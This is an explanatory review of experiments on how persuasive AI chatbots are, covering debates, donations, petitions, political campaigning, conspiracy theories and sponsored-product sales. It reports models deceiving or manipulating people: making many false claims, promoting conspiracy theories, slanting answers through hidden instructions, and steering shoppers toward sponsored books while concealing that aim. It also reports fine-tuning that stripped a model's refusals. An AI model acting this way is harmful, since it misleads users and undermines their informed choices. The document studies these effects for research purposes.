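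Listeners' ratings of their partners also fit this explanation. The limits on the AI took about 12 points off each of its ratings for argument strength and how much listeners had learned, but only 6 or 7 off those for how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the partner understood the listener.

This evidence is partly correlational. The researchers randomized the limits but not the number of claims, so the experiment shows that the limits reduced persuasiveness, but not that having fewer claims did. Shorter messages also have less room for examples, replies to objections and acknowledgment of what the listener wrote. The 89% figure is based on 13 group averages, which usually correlate much more strongly than individual conversations do.

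The coached debaters fit the explanation less well. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, they made about five claims per conversation after coaching. The constrained AI made 12 but was no more persuasive. Going from 37 claims to 12 reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving. At that rate, the debaters should have been more than 3 points less persuasive than the constrained AI. They must have made up the difference, perhaps by choosing better claims or, like Natarajan in 2019, by organizing them better.

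Listeners' beliefs about whether their partner was an AI could explain another part of the lead. The researchers did not reveal which partners were AI, but several hundred words arriving in under a second is a strong clue. The constrained AI scored 7.5 points higher than the unconstrained one on how human it seemed.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an LLM wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was human and others that it was an AI. Participants argued less with a partner they believed to be an AI, and were more persuaded as a result. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, and many described its opinions as fixed or not genuine, so they may have seen little point in arguing back. If the same thing happened in the contests with debaters, making the AI slower and briefer would have made it less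 persuasive partly by making it seem human. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) also found no loss of persuasiveness when AI messages were openly labeled, so telling listeners that they were talking to an AI would probably not have removed its lead.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that listeners could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so getting facts wrong probably did little to make a persuader less convincing. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Talking to a chatbot may therefore leave a listener better or worse informed, depending on the model.

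### Donations to Save the Children

Hackenburg and colleagues ran a further experiment in which listeners could give away real money, because people can change an opinion on a slider without giving anything up. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm, and chose Save the Children as the cause because the firm had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had performed best in the other experiments.

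The researchers changed Claude's instructions for this experiment because earlier research had found that conversations dense with information work well for changing opinions but are less effective at getting people to act. They told Claude to concentrate on concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

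In the revised figures, Claude raised donations by 21.3 points and the canvassers by 6.6, where one point is one penny of the £1 bonus. In the June version, the effects were 17.2 and 6.4, a gap of 10.8 points with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1. In that version, Claude also persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave did so in larger amounts.

Claude's estimated effect was about three times the canvassers', but this ratio is much less certain than the difference between the two effects. In the June version, the interval around the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 points, and dividing by a number that could be close to zero can produce almost any multiple.

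Listeners also rated their partners on seven ways of encouraging donations, including stirring emotions, helping people plan when and how to give, and building up from small commitments to larger ones. They rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven, although its instructions mentioned only one. Claude may have used several methods without being told to. But listeners found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, so a good overall impression may have raised every rating.

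The experiment's main weakness is the small sum involved. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the researchers overstate this result, because giving away a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about ordinary donations. By the figures above, the firm's past donors gave Save the Children an average of about £36.50 each from their own money, whereas listeners in the experiment were deciding about a bonus they had just received. The experiment does show that Claude's advantage extended to donations as well as reported opinions.

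### What was left months later

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners from the policy experiments again months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

| | Just after the conversation | Months later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 15% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |
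| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points | 27% |

The AI's effect did not fade faster than people's, as it might have if the text had merely overwhelmed listeners in the moment. But it is hard to say that it lasted better, because the numbers are so small. A shift of half a point would change the human share from 5% to 12%, and confirming a lead of 1.5 points takes many returning listeners.

Other conversations have had longer-lasting effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. The Miami canvassers' effect on acceptance of transgender people lasted at least three months. The two studies covered different topics, and the canvassers worked face to face, so comparing them doesn't show why some effects last.

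The fading matters less if people act soon after the conversation. A campaign that reaches voters the day before a referendum needs the effect to last only a day, but for one that talks to them in spring about an autumn vote, 1.9 points is the more realistic figure. That is still more than the roughly 1 point that Coppock and colleagues measured immediately after a campaign advertisement, though their advertisements concerned presidential candidates rather than policies.

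### Beyond paid, typed conversations

The listeners earned about £12 an hour and had to stay for at least two turns, so every persuader started with someone's attention. Few people spend 14 minutes typing about policy with a stranger without being paid. The researchers suggest that for mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

Typing probably also put people at a disadvantage. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, far slower than people normally speak. The platform also blocked pasting, which stopped them from secretly copying a chatbot's answers but also from using prepared paragraphs that could have helped them match the AI's length. A spoken conversation would let people go faster and force the AI to go slower, which is closer to the conditions of the test in which the AI and the coached debaters tied.

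Voice and physical presence might also help people build rapport, which canvassers normally rely on. Hackenburg and colleagues expect this to matter less than one might think. They cite research that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages, and no gain in persuasion from adding skilled, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations. Neither finding comes from a comparison of people with AI, so the results of the experiment could still differ face to face or by telephone.

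Linch accepts that AI beats experts under these conditions but considers them contrived, and ranks AI persuasion in general between the median person and the median professional. This ranking is based mainly on how little real-world influence AI persuaders seem to have had so far. It also covers a much wider range of abilities, including building relationships, reaching mass audiences and deceiving people, so it is compatible with a clear AI lead in short policy conversations.

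The experiments tested AI against debaters and canvassers, but not against other professional persuaders such as salespeople, trial lawyers, diplomats or clergy, many of whom work with the same person over weeks or years. Evidence from one other profession, debt collection, is mixed. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied phone calls to borrowers who had missed a payment and found AI substantially less effective than human callers. Bringing in human callers six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those who had dealt only with people, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

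That study dates from March 2025, so its callers used older AI models than most of those that faced the debaters. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports a better result for AI from two randomized field experiments at a loan collection service. AI agents that did not reveal that they were AI outperformed human workers by 49% to 94% when the emotion they displayed suited the situation. When it didn't, they did not necessarily collect more, even though they displayed emotions more accurately than the human workers.

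## Design choices that make a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) was the source of the instruction to supply information, which the AI models followed against the debaters. It reports three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, in which British adults discussed a political opinion with a chatbot for about nine minutes and gave the usual 0 to 100 ratings before and after. Some people took part more than once, so 42,357 people took part 76,977 times. The conversations covered 707 opinions and used 19 models. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and whether it had personal information about the participant.

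According to the published abstract, post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting, which means changing the model's instructions, made them up to 27% more persuasive. These percentages are relative to the effect a model already had. Models told only to "Be as persuasive as you can" moved opinion by 8.34 points on average, compared with 10.60 points for models told to supply facts and evidence.

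Relative gain = (10.60 − 8.34) ÷ 8.34 = 2.26 ÷ 8.34 = 27%

A 27% improvement is therefore a little over 2 points out of 100. The table gives the main results in points.

| Change | Gain | Effect before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Ten times as much computing in general training (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
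| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same, models from OpenAI and xAI | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Training open models on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) | 7.3 |
| An instruction to supply information | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |

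### Conversation or a written message

For the comparison in the first two rows, some participants talked with a model and others read a persuasive message it had written. Conversation was clearly more persuasive at first, but a month later the GPT-4o conversation had an effect of 3.2 points and the message 3.0. The estimate for the message is imprecise (1.5 to 4.5 points), so conversation may have kept a small lead. Still, a campaign that cares about opinion a month from now may do nearly as well with a page of text, which takes a voter about a minute to read.

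### Model size

Researchers usually measure a model's scale by the number of arithmetic operations that went into its general training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared models that differed by a factor of more than 10,000 on this measure. The smallest, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), moved opinion by only 1.2 points. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in computing went with a gain of 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13):

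Predicted gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computing ÷ old computing)

A hundredfold increase would therefore add about 3.2 points. Larger models usually also get more careful post-training, which could explain part of this gain. To control for this, the researchers gave a set of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, the same basic training in conversation. Among these models, each tenfold increase in size still added 1.83 points.

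Scale was a poor guide to how persuasive the leading companies' own models were. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 are probably much larger than GPT-4o, although their developers do not publish the figures. Yet the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the March one, moved it by 8.6. In a direct comparison across all conditions, the two versions differed by 3.5 points. Gaining that much from scale alone would take about 160 times as much computing, according to the formula above.

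OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed between the two versions, so outsiders can't tell which part of the training made GPT-4o more persuasive, or whether anyone at the company intended it.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade, in two ways. The simpler was fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They fine-tuned two open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment and detected no gain in persuasiveness.

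Their other method used a reward model, a separate model that scores replies. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a listener's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent only the one the reward model scored highest.

Suppose a voter tells the tram campaign's chatbot that the line will just raise her taxes. The chatbot drafts three replies. The first gives the cost per household, the second describes a commuter who sold her car, and the third is a question about how the voter gets to work. If the reward model predicts shifts of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 points, respectively, the voter sees the first reply.

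How much this helps depends mainly on how different the drafts are. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve, and so do the scores, the average gain for each reply is:

Gain = r × s × m

Here r is the correlation between the drafts' predicted and actual persuasiveness, s is the standard deviation of their actual persuasiveness, and m depends on the number of drafts (about 1.63 for 12 and 1.87 for 20). Going from 12 drafts to 20 increases the gain by only 15%, while halving s halves the gain. This may be why the reward model improved persuasiveness less for models from OpenAI and xAI. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that the companies' training makes a model's replies more consistent, so there is less difference between the drafts to select from.

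The reward model helped a small open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters), catch up with a much larger one. Llama's effect was 5.9 points without the reward model, but with it Llama was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.5 in the same experiment. The largest gain reported for post-training, 51%, would raise Llama's effect from 5.9 points to 8.9. Llama could already write some persuasive replies but could not reliably identify them.

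The researchers conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. But the system they tested also relied on a large reward model, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, trained on tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured before and after. Anyone copying the method would need similar data and a capable model to do the scoring.

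In a later experiment, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found that imitation did help. They also used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and fine-tuned it first on conspiracy websites, which made it stop refusing requests to persuade, and then on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimization, in which they gave the model pairs of arguments for the same claim and adjusted it toward the more persuasive one. They tested the model after each stage on 835 Americans, who read texts about ten issues. Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 SD, and preference optimization added 0.03 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero.

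The two sets of results may be compatible. Dalmiere and colleagues measured the benefit of imitation against a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites, which is a low standard, whereas the Llama models in the *Science* experiments had already learned to hold ordinary conversations. Preference optimization also changes the model itself rather than picking among finished drafts, and in Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment it reused arguments from the previous stage. That experiment is weaker evidence than the *Science* experiments, where the reward model was the method that worked. Its GPT-4 texts had no more effect than neutral ones, although many other experiments have found GPT-4 persuasive. The researchers also tested single texts rather than conversations, and did not preregister the experiment.

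### Instructions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared the basic instruction with seven others, including telling stories, describing what other people think, and a combination of strategies from which the model could choose. The instruction to supply information was the most persuasive, and the second best was 1.4 points more persuasive than the basic one.

Chatbots were less persuasive when told to appeal to the listener's moral values than when given the basic instruction. The same was true when they were told to use deep canvassing, which means drawing out the listener's own views before arguing and resembles what the Miami canvassers did. Deep canvassing may work less well for a chatbot if people doubt that a machine cares about their experiences. The researchers caution that their results apply to these techniques only as AI models carried them out.

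They attribute the success of the information instruction to claim density, which also tracked persuasiveness in the contests with debaters. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences between all the conditions in the three experiments.

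Chen, Kalla and Le later gave the same information instruction to newer models and found no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. They measured the percentage of people who ended up on the chatbot's side of an issue, so their figures are not comparable with points on the 0 to 100 scale. These are the results from their second experiment, in November 2025:

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
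|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The instruction apparently made Claude and Grok a little more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect by nearly half. GPT-4.1 was also less persuasive with the instruction in their August experiment (12.7 with it, 17.1 without), so the result for GPT-5 is probably not a fluke.

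Chen, Kalla and Le looked for reasons by having GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Opinions shifted most in conversations where the chatbot urged some action, such as calling a state representative, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain instruction. Citing sources and numbers was unrelated to the size of the shift. Opinions shifted less when the chatbot argued directly against the listener.

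These strategies weren't randomly assigned, however, so the ratings don't show that urging action changes minds. A chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the listener is already persuaded, and argue hardest with listeners who resist. The comparison between the two instructions was randomized and is much stronger evidence. It suggests that the benefit of telling a model to provide information depends on the model, perhaps because newer models supply plenty of facts without being asked.

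### Which companies' models persuade most

In the November experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect across both instructions (18.7 percentage points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The order was the same on college tuition and the minimum wage, the two issues from the August experiment. In August, the largest effect also came from a Claude model, Claude Sonnet 4.

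On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok was 6.0 points with a standard error of about 2, so chance is unlikely to explain it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were only 0.9 points apart, too close to rank. Averaging over instructions also obscures the fact that GPT-5 with the plain instruction did as well as Claude with the information instruction. An operator who tried both instructions could have got about the same result from either model.

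All four models moved people further when arguing for the two policies, the more liberal position, than when arguing against them. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, so opponents of a policy heard the case for it and supporters heard the case against it. The difference could come from the participants, the issues or the models. Developers have since released newer versions of all four models, so the ranking applies only to the versions available in late 2025.

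### Personal information

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that tailoring a model's arguments to the listener made them more persuasive by an average of 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64). They gave models the listener's first rating and the reasons for it, fine-tuned them on conversations that included details such as age, ideology and party, and trained reward models to use the same details. No method gained more than 1 point. This estimate is far more precise than the one from the debates with GPT-4, where it is unclear whether personal information helped at all.

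Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different arguments. The small gain suggests that an argument that works on one person tends to work on others too. A profile may also be less useful to a chatbot because it can respond to what the person writes.

Studying what happens when a chatbot gets to know someone takes more than one conversation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's started afresh each day. Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and rated it more competent and useful. Personalization had no detectable effect on any of these trends.

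On the first day, people with personalized chatbots were less inclined to take the advice than people with the plain one, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know too much too soon. But the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so at least in that group the cause was probably the wording of its instructions. The gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day. Because everyone talked with a chatbot, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of repeated conversations from the effect of answering the same questions five times. It also tested personal advice that people had signed up to receive, not political argument.

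### Accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues scored the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from 0 to 100, using an automated system like the one in the contests with debaters. On a sample of 198 messages, the system's scores agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It scored 81% of claims above 50, the researchers' threshold for calling a claim accurate.

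The changes that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Information instruction, GPT-4o (March 2025) | Higher | 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points higher | 12.5 percentage points lower |
| Reward model, open models | 2.3 points higher | 2.2 percentage points lower |
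| Fine-tuning, open models | No clear change | 4.9 percentage points higher |

The information instruction lowers the share of GPT-4o's claims that are accurate, but it roughly doubles the number of accurate claims and more than quadruples the number of inaccurate ones. If GPT-4o makes 25 claims with the instruction and 62% are accurate, the listener hears about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones. If it makes 10 claims without the instruction and 78% are accurate, the listener hears about 8 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones.

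The researchers also estimated the effect of using every method at once. They trained a statistical model on part of their data to predict which combinations would work best, then used it to rank the remaining conversations and measured the actual effect of the top 500. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the effect was 26.1 points. The number of claims per conversation rose from 5.6 to 22.5 and the share rated inaccurate from 16% to 30%, so the number of inaccurate claims rose from about one per conversation to nearly seven.

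This trade-off does not look inevitable, because the false claims themselves do not seem to make a model more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling one Llama model to make up information also did not increase its persuasive effect, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A likely explanation for the trade-off is that a model pushed to produce 25 claims runs out of well-supported ones.

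Accuracy and persuasiveness can also rise together. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. In the later contests with debaters, some AI models were more accurate and more persuasive than their human opponents.

An operator may nevertheless have little incentive to prevent inaccuracy. Listeners in those contests couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so a campaign that tracks only opinion would not notice the problem. A reward model that predicts only changes in opinion, as this one did, would not detect it either. Someone would have to fund separate fact-checking.

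### Changing opinions and getting people to act

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults each talked with a chatbot for about seven minutes. Most of the chatbots had instructions to get the person to sign a petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, without revealing that aim. The others chatted about a neutral topic. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate web page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

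The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised donations to the organization by about 8 pence per person in the first experiment.

What worked on opinions did not work especially well on signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies:

| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
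| Choosing freely among all the others | 23.7 percentage points |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Building up from small commitments | 20.6 |
| Supplying information about the issue | 16.2 |

The four strategies not shown fell between the top and bottom rows. Supplying information was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still increased signatures, and all eight strategies were within 7.5 percentage points of each other on that measure. The choice of strategy mattered much more for opinions, where some strategies had no significant effect.

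Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no correlation between how much a strategy changed opinions and how much it increased signing (r = 0.18 across the eight strategies, and 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment). With so few conditions, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. A correlation across eight strategies has to exceed about 0.7 to pass the usual significance test. Other evidence supports their view that the two effects work differently. Strategies that taught people more changed their opinions more (r = 0.85) but did not get more signatures.

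Opinions also changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already did. In the tram example, a resident who rates the line at 90 can't move much higher on the scale, but a chatbot can still get her to sign. An experiment that measures only opinions would record almost no effect from this conversation.

Signing a petition takes a minute or two, and these participants were already at a screen and being paid to take part. The results may not apply to actions that require more commitment, such as volunteering or changing a vote.

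### What developers and operators each control

By choosing a model's size and training, the developer determines how persuasive it is before anyone gives it instructions. The developer can also train it to refuse to persuade, but the models in these experiments rarely refused. In the November experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, only one conversation included a refusal, in which Claude presented both sides instead.

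An operator can make most of the other design choices. It can choose the most persuasive model on the market, write the system prompt, add personal information and decide whether to hold a conversation or send a message. It can also add a reward model without the developer's help, because this requires only the text of several possible replies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used one with GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, whose internals they could not access. Fine-tuning requires either an open model or a service that the developer chooses to offer. With an open model, an operator can do the post-training itself, including removing refusals, as Dalmiere and colleagues did.

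The system prompt is by far the cheapest of these tools. In the *Science* experiments, telling a model to supply information increased its persuasiveness as much as the scale formula predicts for more than 25 times the training compute. But the developer's training also determines how a model responds to that instruction. The same instruction would have made GPT-5 less persuasive, and an operator would have found this out only by testing the chatbot on people.

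## Experiments in which the chatbot was given a side

Operators can use a chatbot's system prompt to choose which side it takes and how it argues. To measure how the choice of side affects users, researchers randomly assign people to chatbots instructed to take opposite sides.

### Campaigning for a candidate

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. The chatbot had little effect on people who already preferred its candidate, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. People who preferred the other candidate moved 2 to 4 points toward the chatbot's candidate on a 100-point scale.

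Accounts of the paper disagree about which voters moved further. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. Science News reports that Harris voters moved by almost four points and Trump voters by 2.3. Both shifts are larger than the roughly 1 point that Coppock and colleagues measured for the average campaign advertisement.

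The effects were much larger when Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections. A chatbot arguing for the less favored candidate moved opinion by about 10 points. The largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Human canvassers also do better on ballot measures than in general elections. People who knew less about politics moved furthest.

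Few participants changed how they planned to vote. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University, told Science News that the chatbots didn't change people's view of their own candidate but made them feel warmer toward the opposing one. A month later the effects were weaker but still detectable.

The chatbots' claims were mostly accurate, but in all three countries and across the models, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that this happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful, and they attribute it to imbalances in the models' knowledge. An operator who chooses a side may therefore unintentionally affect how many false claims users hear.

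### A hidden political lean

The participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, did not tell people that their chatbot might take a side. They gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to help with two tasks. For two thirds of them, software added a hidden instruction to each message to make the model answer as a liberal or as a conservative. The rest used the model without a political instruction.

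In the first task, people learned about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About four in five began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion, but their own opinions still shifted. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model moved both Democrats and Republicans to the right of people who had used the neutral one. The regression coefficients were 1.44 and 1.42, or about four times the odds of a more conservative shift (e^1.42 ≈ 4.1).

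The second task was to divide a city's spare funds among four services. Participants submitted a first budget, discussed it with the model and then submitted a final one. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose model was biased against their party.

| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
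| Republicans with the liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Each group moved about 8% of the money toward the other party's priorities. Almost half the participants asked the model for its opinion in this task, so they were more open to its lean than when they were looking something up.

Fisher and colleagues found no clear difference in the persuasion techniques the three models used. But each model emphasized different aspects of the same decision, which a model can do without making any false statements. The conservative model talked about the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one about fairness and vulnerable residents.

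Slightly more than half of the people who used a slanted model said afterward that it was biased, and they were influenced about as much as those who hadn't noticed. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected in one comparison, but the others showed little sign of this. Neither result is strong, because the groups were small and people were not randomly assigned to them. The experiment used a single model that is now several generations old, and measured opinions only right after the conversation.

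### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with an LLM reduced belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same method could increase belief. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. They then talked with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

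The models were allowed to lie unless the table notes a truth-only instruction. The last column gives the share of false claims among the checkable claims the model made when promoting a theory.

| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
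| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

These are changes from before the conversation to after it, because no group had a neutral conversation for comparison. In earlier experiments of this kind, people who talked with the AI about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs.

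Without the truth-only instruction, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them. But large changes toward the truth were more common than large changes away from it. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. People who heard the case for their theory rated the arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more. Participants had chosen a theory they found partly believable, so a chatbot that supported it may have seemed more agreeable.

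Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds but left its ability to refute them roughly intact. In about 15% of conversations, it did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it while laying out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the effect of the standard version. Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to true statements presented misleadingly, for example by leaving out context, which checking individual claims would not catch.

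GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in late 2025, behaved much the same way without being told to say only true things. When told to promote a theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. OpenAI's training had evidently made it hard for an operator to get the model to promote these theories. Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the instruction to promote a theory in 88% to 97% of conversations.

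As in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, more frequent false claims did not make a model more convincing. Gemini's claims were false more than twice as often as Claude's, but they raised belief by less.

After the first experiment, the researchers used a second conversation to rebut each false claim the chatbot had made, and belief dropped to 5.8 points below where it had started. This correction came immediately and covered exactly what the person had just heard, which would be hard to arrange outside an experiment.

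People's willingness to post publicly about a theory changed less evenly in the two directions than their belief in it did. In the last experiment, 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. A chatbot that argued against the theory reduced the share who would probably post in its favor by 23.9 percentage points. A chatbot that argued for the theory increased that share by at most about 9 points, an amount that chance could explain. People may be more careful about a dubious claim when their reputation is at stake. If so, a chatbot that spreads a false belief may change what people think without much changing what they say online.

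### Recommending sponsored products

Operators also have commercial reasons to give a chatbot a side. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalog of 5,495 titles. Software randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so random picks would have been sponsored about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

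| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

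The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

People chose sponsored books about as often with a chatbot as with a search page, unless the chatbot was instructed to sell them. When it was, most people chose a sponsored book, and fewer than a quarter noticed any bias. The five models did not differ significantly. Telling the model to hide its intent reduced sponsored choices by about a third but roughly halved the detection score.

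The models praised sponsored books, but the size of the effect was more closely linked to how they treated unsponsored books than to this praise. They added caveats to unsponsored books or described them in a flat sentence or two. The researchers did not randomize these tactics, so the link may partly reflect differences among the customers who prompted the models to use them.

Participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, so people seemed to value the books they had been steered toward about as much as other people valued theirs. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, about 5% of the people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot changed their minds and took the dollar. But choosing a book worth a few dollars is a low-stakes decision, and many of the sponsored titles may have suited people well,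 so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could sell someone an unsuitable mortgage.

### Slant that nobody asked for

A chatbot can also influence people when its operator hasn't chosen a side. The neutral model in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues had no political instruction, but on topics that liberals usually support, it moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. The liberal version had no detectable effect beyond that. The neutral model's effect could come from a slant in its training, or people who had never heard of a policy could have liked it once they knew what it did.

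Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, studied two sources of slant in AI-written accounts of history. Latent bias is already in the model, while prompting bias comes from the instructions. A rule that covers only what operators write in their prompts would not prevent latent bias.

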